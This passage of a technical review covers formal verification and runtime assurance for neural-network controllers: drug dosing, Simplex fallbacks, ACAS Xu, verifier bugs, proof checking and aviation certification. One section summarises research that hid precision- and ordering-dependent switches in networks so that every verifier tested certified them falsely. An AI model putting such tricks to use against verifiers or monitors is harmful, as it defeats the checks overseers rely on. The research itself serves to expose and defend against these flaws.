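where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). With illustrative rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after 2.6 hours and equals 0.77 D/V.

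The formula is curved in t but proportional to D, and this makes the network check possible. If f(c) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration c, the condition for these rates is

c + 0.77 f(c)/V ≤ limit

This is linear, so Marabou, a standard network verifier, can check it. The network has five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. The check covers every permitted combination of concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

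The Rocq proof then extends the condition to any number of doses by induction. All earlier doses have peaked by the time the network chooses a new one, so their combined contribution can only fall. The Vehicle language generates both the Marabou queries and the matching Rocq assumption from one specification, so an engineer can't accidentally prove one condition and check another.

Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so Rocq would not detect an error in Marabou. The induction is valid for any patient's rates, but the condition sent to Marabou contains specific numbers, so a patient with different rates needs another check.

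The theorem also undercounts the drug, because its total includes the doses the controller gives but not whatever was in the blood at the start. The initial level limits the first dose, but later doses depend on a total that omits it. The theorem therefore does not bound the true concentration for a patient who starts with some vancomycin in the blood. Adding the leftover drug to the total would probably repair the proof if the level of that drug has already peaked, since it can then only decline.

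The proof also does not show whether the treatment works, since a network that prescribed almost no antibiotic would meet the condition too. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate its performance, because they wanted only to show that a trained network could meet the condition.

### Where control envelopes come from

The main objection to the two-part method is that someone must already know a good control envelope. For a car facing a wall, school physics is enough to find one. Kabra and colleagues accept that the general problem is hard. They say engineers can usually list a system's actions and equations, but finding the exact conditions under which each action is safe takes insight, and most first designs are wrong.

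Kopylov and colleagues' work on an off-road vehicle shows how much effort it can take to prove a set of safe actions. The vehicle had to reach a point with a given heading and speed. They replaced the usual position and velocity with the centres of the tightest left and right turns, which let them describe the safe region with lines and circles. Their first version was too conservative to be useful, so they revised the conditions and the proofs. The result still assumes that the vehicle has no width, steers instantly and drives on flat ground. They used the envelope to guard the network during operation but did not prove that the network obeys it.

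Software can find the envelope. In CESAR, the program by Kabra and colleagues, the engineer writes the model with blanks where the conditions belong. The program treats control as a game in which the controller picks actions and an opponent decides how long each one lasts, up to the limit T. The controller should be able to win from every state in the safe region. Solving the repeated game directly would take too long, so CESAR solves a simpler game that is harder for the controller to win. For the train, it allows only braking, which gives the condition that the remaining distance exceeds v²/(2B). This restriction excludes no safe states, because if constant braking cannot save the train, no other strategy can. CESAR then works out when one cycle of acceleration keeps the train in that region, which gives the rule derived above. For systems that have to switch between actions, it can consider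 a limited number of switches.

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that make their own choices, such as another car that may brake or accelerate, and to goals such as reaching a target. It proves that a most permissive solution always exists. The algorithm for finding a usable formula still relies on a separate procedure to propose loop invariants, so part of the original difficulty remains.

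A language model can also make the proposals. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) includes instructions for a model to give a simple strategy in plain steps, to be translated later into formal constraints. If a prover checks the result, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make an unsafe system pass. The instructions allow the strategy to assume special starting conditions, so a correct answer may cover only a small region.

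The engineer does not need to know every property of the plant. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) considers a train whose effective braking rate differs from a nominal rate B by an unknown amount of up to F, which varies along the track. Assuming the worst case, B − F, is always safe but can make the train brake earlier than necessary. With B = 6 m/s² and F = 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 40 m, compared with 33.3 m at the nominal rate. Measurements during operation can tighten the estimate, but the guarantee then becomes statistical.

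These replies weaken the objection most for systems with a few variables and a simple emergency action, such as braking. Engineers can also reuse a proved envelope to check any number of networks, as the collision avoidance study did. Teuber and colleagues see a different bottleneck for further case studies: few of the available networks are safe over unlimited time.

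## Enforcing an envelope while the system runs

A network that fails verification, or is too large for any verifier, can still control a plant safely if a trusted component can override it. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The proof covers only the trusted component.

The US Air Force's F-16s carry such a system, with the pilot as the unproved controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

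### The Simplex architecture

Most such designs follow an architecture called Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It pairs an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety proof with a simpler fallback controller that has one. At the start of each decision period, a monitor reads the plant's state and computes which states the plant could be in one period later if the advanced controller stayed in control. If the fallback could keep the plant safe from all of those states, the advanced controller's action goes to the plant; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

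The fallback can be much less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which still builds its runtime protection around Simplex, stresses that the two controllers don't have to offer the same functions. A fallback for a delivery drone might only be able to land the drone.

In the running example, suppose a large unverified network drives the plant through the same motor, so its output always lies between −1 and 1. The two-neuron network can serve as the fallback, because once the state is between −5 and 5, this network keeps it there forever.

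### Why the switch comes before the boundary

A monitor that switches to the fallback only after the state passes 5 switches too late. From x = 4.9, an output of 1 takes the state to 6.88 in one step, and the fallback cannot bring it back. The network may therefore keep control only where its worst action still leads to a state the fallback can handle. That requires 1.2x + 1 ≤ 5, so the monitor must switch once x exceeds 3.33.

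*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut that shrinks the fallback's region by the state's maximum rate of change times the step length. In the example, the state can move by at most 2 per step within the region, so the shortcut puts the threshold at 3.

Anything that delays or weakens the fallback lowers the threshold further. If the handover takes one extra step, the network can act twice before the fallback does, and the threshold falls to 1.94. If the handover is immediate but there is a disturbance of up to 0.2 per step, the fallback can hold only the range from −4 to 4, and the threshold is 2.33.

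The rule derived earlier for the car approaching a wall also works as a switching condition. At 20 m/s, the fallback must take over 36.0 m from the wall. If the brakes then take half a second to engage, and the car continues at the 20.2 m/s it has reached, the switch must happen 10.1 m earlier. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing fallback designs for ignoring such deadlines.

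A monitor that checks the proposed action as well as the state can leave the network in control for longer. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a formula for this rule. The monitor predicts the next state under the proposed action and passes the action on if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's action. In the example, this rule keeps the network in control at x = 4 as long as its output is at most 0.2.

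The switch to the fallback controller need not happen much earlier than necessary. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier function to derive switching conditions that take little computation. In tests on a simulated microgrid, the fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

### What has to be proved

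The safety argument needs a proof about each trusted part:

| Part | What has to be proved | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | It keeps the plant in a region that contains no accidents, under every allowed disturbance | The two-neuron network keeps the state between −5 and 5 |
| Switching region | From every state where the network may act, any action it can output leaves the plant in the fallback's region one period later | From −3.33 to 3.33, every output between −1 and 1 leads to a state between −5 and 5 |
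| Monitor and switch | They apply the test correctly and finish in time | The software compares x with 3.33 at every step |
| Network | Nothing | – |

Safety follows by induction, provided the plant starts in the fallback controller's region and the equations that model the plant are correct. If the plant is in that region at the start of a period, it is still there at the end, whichever controller acted.

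Sometimes nobody has a formula for the fallback's region. For plants with a known emergency action, such as hard braking in a car, Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative that defines the region implicitly by what that action can achieve. The monitor must then predict the emergency manoeuvre during operation, which has only recently become practical for complicated systems.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

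An action filter changes the network's action as little as possible, whereas Simplex replaces it completely. In the running example, suppose the network outputs 0.5 at x = 4, which would take the state to 5.3. Simplex would substitute −1, moving the state to 3.8. A filter would substitute 0.2, the permitted action closest to 0.5, moving the state to 5. This is safe but leaves only one permitted action at the next step.

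Barrier functions let a designer slow the system's approach to the edge of the envelope. With B(x) = 5 − |x|, the filter can require B to keep at least half its value at each step. At x = 4, B is 1, so it must be at least 0.5 after the next step. The filter outputs −0.3, and the state moves to 4.5.

In continuous time, the filter enforces the condition B′ ≥ −αB from earlier. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, the condition is a linear inequality in the action, and finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every period. A filter that acts only at sampling times needs extra margin for the plant's motion between samples.

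The guarantee is as strong as that of Simplex. A system that starts in the region stays there whatever action the network outputs. This depends on a proof that every state in the region has at least one permitted action. A barrier function that has been trained but not verified does not provide this proof.

### Monitors generated from a proof

ModelPlex generates a monitor from a control envelope proved in differential dynamic logic. The monitor uses the same condition that the previous section used to check a network in advance, but checks it for one state and one action at a time as the system runs. If a car is 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the monitor rejects accelerating at 2 m/s², because the car would then need 36.0 m to stop. It accepts braking at 4 m/s², which requires 33.99 m.

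Kopylov and colleagues generated a monitor of this kind for their off-road vehicle. It consists of a few inequalities, so it needs almost no computation, and it could guard any other controller equally well. The proof shows that an accepted action is safe and that a safe action will also exist at every later state until the vehicle reaches its waypoint. This guarantee applies to the proof's model, which assumes that the controller can intervene at any instant. The monitor worked well in a simulation that resembled this model, but Kopylov and colleagues still needed a model closer to the real vehicle.

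### Checking a certificate function during operation

The methods so far assume that the region has already been proved safe. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, postpone part of that proof until the system is running. A full proof has to cover the whole state space, but any one run visits very little of it. Their monitor checks a neural barrier function only over the states the plant could reach within the next few seconds.

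At each observation, the monitor computes an over-approximation of the reachable states, using limits on the controller's output but no access to the controller itself. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise the monitor follows the edge of the barrier function's region from piece to piece, much as Ren and colleagues' verifier does, but tests only the pieces that the plant could reach in time. A failed test triggers the fallback.

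The method is sound if every check finishes before the next observation. The monitor has to look ahead by the desired warning time plus two observation intervals, because one interval passes while the check runs and another passes before the next result arrives.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite approaching another in orbit, a problem with six state variables and a control action every 0.1 seconds. They compared it with a conventional verifier on four barrier functions, using 323 simulated runs:

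| Barrier function | Conventional verifier | Runs with a warning, 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 nodes | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 nodes | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 nodes | undecided after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 nodes | refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The third row is the most useful result because the monitor found faults that the verifier had not found in two hours. The last two rows also show that a faulty barrier function can be adequate for much of the state space, since most short lookaheads found no violation.

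The checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available, but soundness requires every check to finish on time, and an average does not establish that. Checks take longest near the edge of the region, where the monitor has more pieces to test. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a warning there may leave the fallback too little time to act.

### ACAS Xu with the tables as a fallback

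For ACAS Xu, the original lookup tables can serve as the fallback. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) combines the networks with a small extract from the tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The designers divided the state space into 304,000 boxes and used network verifiers to check whether, throughout each box, the network gives only advice that the tables also give. They stored the table entries for every box that failed. In operation, the system first looks for the current state among the stored boxes and runs the network only if it isn't there.

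In the two best versions, the networks agreed with the tables 95.4% and 95.8% of the time, and the stored extracts took up just 162 and 39 kilobytes. The box check covered only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at two fixed speeds.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built an open version for simplified horizontal and vertical collision avoidance systems. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored each point where the network was wrong:

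| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Share of grid points left to the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored points | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The vertical system needs far more storage because its grid has about 36 million points, compared with 2 million for the horizontal one. Both still fit in current aircraft computers, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). A full-scale system would be much larger because the standards cover many more speeds and situations.

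The 2021 design guarantees agreement with the tables throughout each box, while the newer one guarantees it only at grid points and rounds every other state to the nearest point. Neither design directly proves that collisions are avoided, so the safety of the closed loop still depends on the tables.

A network can also be right over most of the domain but wrong where errors matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the correct advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states that require a turn. Boniol and colleagues add that stored extracts offset some of the compression and complicate the design. Instead of a network, they use decision diagrams, which compress the tables by merging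 repeated parts and reproduce the advice exactly.

### A standard for aircraft

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets engineering requirements for runtime assurance. Its publisher, the standards organisation ASTM, lists the 2021 edition as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, described the revision while it was in progress. At that time, the title covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. It now covers aircraft systems in general, although the text is still aimed mainly at unmanned ones.

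The practice applies to any "complex function" that its developers did not build to accepted aviation standards, such as a neural network or a commercial car component. Four types of trusted parts surround this function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorously the designer must develop these parts. Mathematical proof is one way to meet that requirement, but ASTM does not require it.

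ASTM separates the bounds that the system must never cross from the earlier threshold at which recovery starts. In the running example, these could be 5 and 3.33. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and must also calculate the system's coverage, meaning the states where some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. If the fallback works up to x = 5 but the monitor's sensor reads only up to 4, coverage ends at 4. The aircraft may use the system only within its coverage.

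### Missing fallbacks, lost performance and shared sensors

The approach fails without an adequate fallback. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. For the vancomycin controller, withholding further doses would avoid toxic levels but leave the infection untreated. A fallback can also stop working when it is most needed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage changes the plant, so a fallback designed for the intact system may not control the damaged one.

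*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) addresses the narrower problem of a fallback that works well but has not been proven safe, and replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. This can work if the monitor always holds a plan it has already checked, and lets the network act only when there is a new safe plan to follow afterwards. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions even though they occasionally output unsafe commands. The method only helps when a safe plan exists and nobody can prove in advance that the fallback will find it.

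Frequent switching reduces performance. In the running example, one push of 1 at x = 3.3 takes the state to 4.96. The fallback then needs 21 steps to bring it back below 3.33, and the network's actions go unused during that time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control permanently. They return control to the network once it is safe, and retrain the network during operation on the situations that triggered the switch. Returning control too readily causes rapid switching back and forth, which ASTM advises designers to prevent. Setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away helps, but it keeps the fallback in control for longer.

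The monitor may also read the same faulty sensors as the network, so both can be wrong at once. ASTM's input manager reduces this risk by rejecting impossible values and comparing independent measurements, but an error that passes those checks can still make the monitor fail.

### Replacing the network

The proof does not depend on the network, so replacing the network does not invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of runtime assurance, and ASTM designed the 2021 edition to allow upgrades of the complex function with few changes to an existing approval.

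The new network still has to satisfy the assumptions behind the switching region. If the upgrade includes a stronger motor that lets the network output 2, while the fallback still uses at most 1, the threshold in the running example falls from 3.33 to 2.5. A larger network may also take longer to run. If the car's decision period grows from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the fallback has to take over when the car is 47 m from the wall instead of 36 m.

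The network is harder to replace in the hybrid ACAS Xu designs, because the stored entries record the errors of one network. A replacement needs a new check of the whole domain and a new set of entries. The procedure is automatic, and Christensen and colleagues note that it can make even a poor network agree with the tables, but every error adds to the stored entries.

A replacement network that is safe under the monitor can still be a worse controller than the old one. If it outputs more unsafe actions, the fallback will be in control more of the time. ASTM therefore warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function, and a new network still needs testing to measure how often the monitor would override it.

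## What a proof assumes about the real system and the verification tool

All the proofs so far concern mathematical models. They assume that the plant follows its equations, that the controller acts on time and reads the true state, that the network computes in exact arithmetic, and that the verification software has no bugs. Each assumption has failed in a published case or can fail in the running example.

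### The plant's equations

Suppose the real plant in the running example grows faster than the model's 20% per step. At 25%, a state of 4 goes to 5 − 1 = 4, so the region from −4 to 4 is still invariant, but with no margin. At 26%, the state goes from 4 to 4.04, then to 4.09, and passes the accident limit of 10 at the sixteenth step. The proof is still correct, but it is about a plant that grows by 20%.

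An engineer can look for such errors by comparing predictions with measurements. From x = 3 the model predicts 2.6, so if the proof allows a disturbance of 0.2, a measured state above 2.8 shows that an assumption is wrong. But a plant that grows by 26% differs from the prediction by 0.06x, which exceeds 0.2 only when x is above 3.33. A working controller keeps the state near zero, where the comparison can't detect this error.

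The vancomycin controller has such a gap. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients whose volume, the amount of fluid the drug spreads through, depends on age and weight. The condition they verified uses one fixed volume, because adjusting it for age and weight would make the condition nonlinear. The peak concentration is inversely proportional to the volume, so a patient whose volume is 20% smaller than assumed has a 25% higher peak from the same dose. Using the smallest plausible volume in the condition would account for this error, but it would lower the permitted doses for everyone else.

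### When the controller acts

A closed-loop proof also makes assumptions about when the controller reads the state and how long each action lasts. In the 2026 ARCH competition, immrax reached the opposite verdict from the other tools on the single pendulum because it does not support sampled control. The pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, the controller picks a new torque every 0.05 seconds, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this with sampled control, in about four seconds or less. With continuous control, immrax found a run in which the angle had not reached the permitted range by 0.5 seconds.

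Both answers are correct, each for its own loop. This controller does worse when it reacts faster. Sasaki and colleagues say the interpretation also matters for a second benchmark, attitude control, but they report immrax's result there as falsified in one place and verified in another.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose each action in the running example reaches the plant one step late, and no control acts on the first step. A state of 4 then immediately goes to 4.8, outside the region from −4 to 4. A state of 4.2 goes to 5.04 and never comes back. Even near zero, the system no longer settles. From 0.5, it oscillates forever, reaching up to 0.625 on either side of zero.

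The remedy is to include the timing in the model, as the proof for the car approaching a wall does with its reaction time T. To represent a delayed action, the model needs an extra state variable that stores the action until it reaches the plant.

### What the controller sees

Most closed-loop proofs assume that the network reads the true state, whereas real controllers work from an estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimate as the true state plus an error of limited size, and assume the worst error at every moment. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value V for each state on a grid. V is the smallest margin from failure that the system will have during the rest of the run if all errors are as harmful as possible. The computation starts at the end of the run, where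 V is simply the present margin, and works backwards. At each point it looks for the error e that makes V fall fastest, by minimising

∇V · f(x, π(x + e))

where π is the controller and f gives the plant's motion. States with a positive V at the start are safe.

The first case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera's images, and a simple formula sets the turn rate. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator. They found that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those observed. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the aircraft can leave the runway under the original controller, but not under one with different settings.

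The remaining 0.32% matters because a 20-second run uses many images. The percentage also describes only one set of simulated images, so it gives no limit on the errors under weather or lighting that the set leaves out. V is a numerical solution on a grid with 101 points per variable, which adds some error.

In the second case study, a neural network steers a rover that drives in the dark to save energy. The error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until the rover switches on its headlights. α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output over every estimate within the error limit, and the value computation assumes the worst action within those bounds. Lin and colleagues used the result to derive a rule for switching on the lights only when safety requires it. They also checked the optimiser that the network imitates by running 10,000 random simulations from each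 grid state, but these missed many unsafe states that the value computation found.

Modeling vision as the true state plus an error avoids having to describe the images themselves, which is the hardest part. Lin and colleagues point out that the bound on this error can always be made wide enough to cover every error that will occur. But nobody knows the necessary width in advance, and they leave richer models of the camera to future work.

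A benchmark at the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual open-loop competition, does model the camera. It projects a dense three-dimensional map of a room onto images of 32 by 56 pixels, and the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give a typical movement as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the taxiing aircraft covers in two millionths of a second.

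### The arithmetic the network runs on

Nearly all network verifiers treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits, so the precision and the order of additions can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 has one binary digit too many to store in 32-bit format.

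Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a classifier of handwritten digits as a hidden switch. The network was right 98.11% of the time at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They also made switches that respond to the order of additions. One of these networks, run on the same graphics processor with the same software, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. They then tested ten configurations of eight verification methods. Every configuration certified at least some images for the network with the precision switch, and also for the network with the best-hidden of the three order switches.

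These faults were deliberate, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier is itself formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic. It certifies local robustness within a stated distance of a given image. Murray found counterexamples for all three networks tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found none at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

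Murray then added a million to the output of every node in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

To account for rounding error, Murray computes a separate limit on it and requires that much extra margin. The theory behind this method was checked in Rocq, but the program that applies the method is unverified. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations in advance, so that the verifier can follow exactly the same steps. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Another option is to verify the program code instead of the formula.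 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives an example of a problem this can catch. The SoftSign function, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. However, software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

All the false certificates here concern image classifiers. For an honestly built controller whose proof has some margin, ordinary rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is a disturbance of only about one part in ten million. The danger is greater when the network comes from a supplier the engineer has no reason to trust.

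### What a disturbance bound buys and costs

A proof that allows for a disturbance covers several of these gaps at once, whatever causes them. In the running example, the region from −4 to 4 has a slack of 0.2, the margin found earlier with the barrier function. The table shows how large each error can be, on its own, before the region stops being invariant:

| Error | Largest the region can absorb |
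|---|---|
| Plant grows faster than 20% per step | 25% |
| Outside push on the plant | 0.2 per step |
| Motor weaker than assumed | 80% of full strength |
| Motor command rounded to fixed steps | Steps of 0.4 |
| Error in the measured state | 3.2 |

The first four errors all reduce the same slack. A plant that grows by 23% uses 0.12 of this slack at x = 4, leaving 0.08 for everything else. Measurement errors do much less harm, because at x = 4 the network pushes with full strength for any reading of 1 or more. Treating a measurement error as an outside push of the same size would limit the allowable error to 0.2, while modelling it where it enters the loop allows sixteen times as much.

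Allowing for a larger disturbance shrinks the envelope. If the disturbance can reach w per step, the largest envelope in the running example extends from −5(1 − w) to 5(1 − w), so each additional 0.1 in w moves each end inward by 0.5. When w is 0.8, the envelope is −1 to 1, and above 0.8 no envelope exists.

The bound is also an assumption, but testing whether an error stays below a stated number is easier than showing that a model is exact.

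### Errors in the verifier

No disturbance bound protects against a bug in the verifier, because the bug may also make the calculated slack wrong. Such bugs are common. In the main track of the 2026 VNN-COMP, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for an early prototype, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof.

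The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they detect a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to contain counterexamples that ordinary searches do not find. These networks exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Errors can also arise when a result passes from one tool to another. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues had to reword their dosing condition. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the new version only requires the dose to be below a small number ε, and they count such a dose as zero. But their network always prescribes a little of the drug, so a patient exactly at the limit would go slightly above it. The condition the Rocq proof assumes is therefore not strictly true, though the excess is negligible if ε is small enough.

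### Proofs that a second program can check

If a verifier outputs its proof, a much simpler program can check it. Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on that input. A proof that no counterexample exists is a tree of cases, and in each case the network reduces to linear equations that contradict the limits on the variables.

In the running example, one case is whether a state x between 1 and 4 can lead to a next state y of 4 or more. Both nodes are inactive there, so y − 1.2x + 1 = 0. But y is at least 4 and 1.2x is at most 4.8, so the left-hand side is at least 0.2, which is a contradiction. In a larger network, the proof of each case is a list of multipliers that combine many equations into one similar contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. An optimisation program is needed to find the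 multipliers, but they can be checked with arithmetic alone.

Marabou can produce such proofs, but they are long. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shortened them by removing intermediate results that the final contradictions don't use. The table gives averages, with proof size measured in lists of multipliers:

| Networks | Time to find the proof | Proof size | Shortened | Time to check | Shortened |
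|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 266 s | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Certificate functions for control systems | 87 s | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Image classifier | 1,278 s | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

Shortening the proofs made verification 7% to 24% slower on these three sets of networks, but it saved memory. Without shortening, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The simplest version of the method eliminated these failures, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit. All the networks are small. The largest, the image classifier, has 1,750 nodes.

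The checker has to be trustworthy too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of its core. Exact arithmetic makes checking slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) found that an early version took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker. If that ratio still held, an average shortened ACAS Xu proof would take about 20 minutes to check.

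General-purpose solvers have the same problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. One of the solvers is Z3, which researchers also use to check certificate functions. Philipp's remedy is to accept a solver's answer only when a formally verified checker has approved its proof. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs of their correctness. In a test on 20 software packages, the checkers approved all 3,726 answers they examined.

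The fastest network verifiers are still some way from meeting this standard. *TorchLean* (2026) provides basic bound propagation in the proof assistant Lean, including an interval method that is proved sound, but its developers are still working on the full α,β-CROWN method. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs at VNN-COMP as a longer-term goal.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed using proofs of this kind for AI systems far more general than controllers. It called for a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. In the running example, the world model is the equation x_next = 1.2x + u, and the specification is that x stays within 10 of zero.

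The main dispute is about the world model. Supporters argue that it does not have to be exact, since it can allow a range of possibilities where something is uncertain, as a disturbance bound does, and that AI systems can help people write the models and proofs. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. For threats such as new pathogens, Dickson argued, nobody has a detailed enough model of the human body or could measure the starting conditions it would need. Allowing a wider range of possibilities does not fully answer this objection, because a world model broad enough to be true could be too broad to support a useful proof. In the running example, a disturbance bound above 0.8 has this effect, since it leaves no envelope to prove.

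Since then, AI has taken over much of the writing of proofs and verifiers. People reviewed only the specifications of Philipp's checkers, not the code or the proofs. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built by prompting an AI model and call "vibe-coded", came second at the 2026 VNN-COMP with no incorrect results.

World models have advanced much less. A proof checker is easy to model because only its input file and the rules of logic matter. The physical plants in the 2026 ARCH benchmarks have at most 12 state variables, and the vancomycin proof treats the body as a single container. None of these comes close to a model of the environment a general AI system would act in.

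## Whether a verified envelope can serve as certification evidence

A company that has proved a safety envelope for its controller still has to persuade a regulator to approve the product. Whether the proof is valid is a mathematical question, and the previous section described what can go wrong. Even a valid proof is admissible only if the regulator's rules allow it to count towards some requirement. An admissible proof may still settle only a small part of the application, because the regulator also wants to know other things, such as how the company chose its training data and what the pilot has to do.

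Aviation is a good place to examine this because its rules already cover formal proof. The argument for using an envelope as evidence needs five premises:

| Premise | In the running example |
|---|---|
| The proved property expresses a real safety requirement | Keeping x between −4 and 4 prevents the accident at 10 |
| The proof is about the installed network | The network on the motor's computer behaves like the one analysed |
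| The verification tool can be trusted | The program that checked every state from −4 to 4 has no bug that affects the result |
| The system can tell when the proof applies | A sensor shows whether x is between −4 and 4 |
| The authority has a route to accept the proof | A published rule, or an agreement about this product, gives credit for it |

### Proof under the existing software rules

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It sets objectives for requirements, code and testing, which become more demanding as the consequences of a failure worsen, from level D (minor) to level A (catastrophic). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, the FAA in its circular *AC 20-115D* and EASA in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). *AMC 20-115D* also allows applicants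 to use another method if it gives equivalent safety and EASA approves it for that product.

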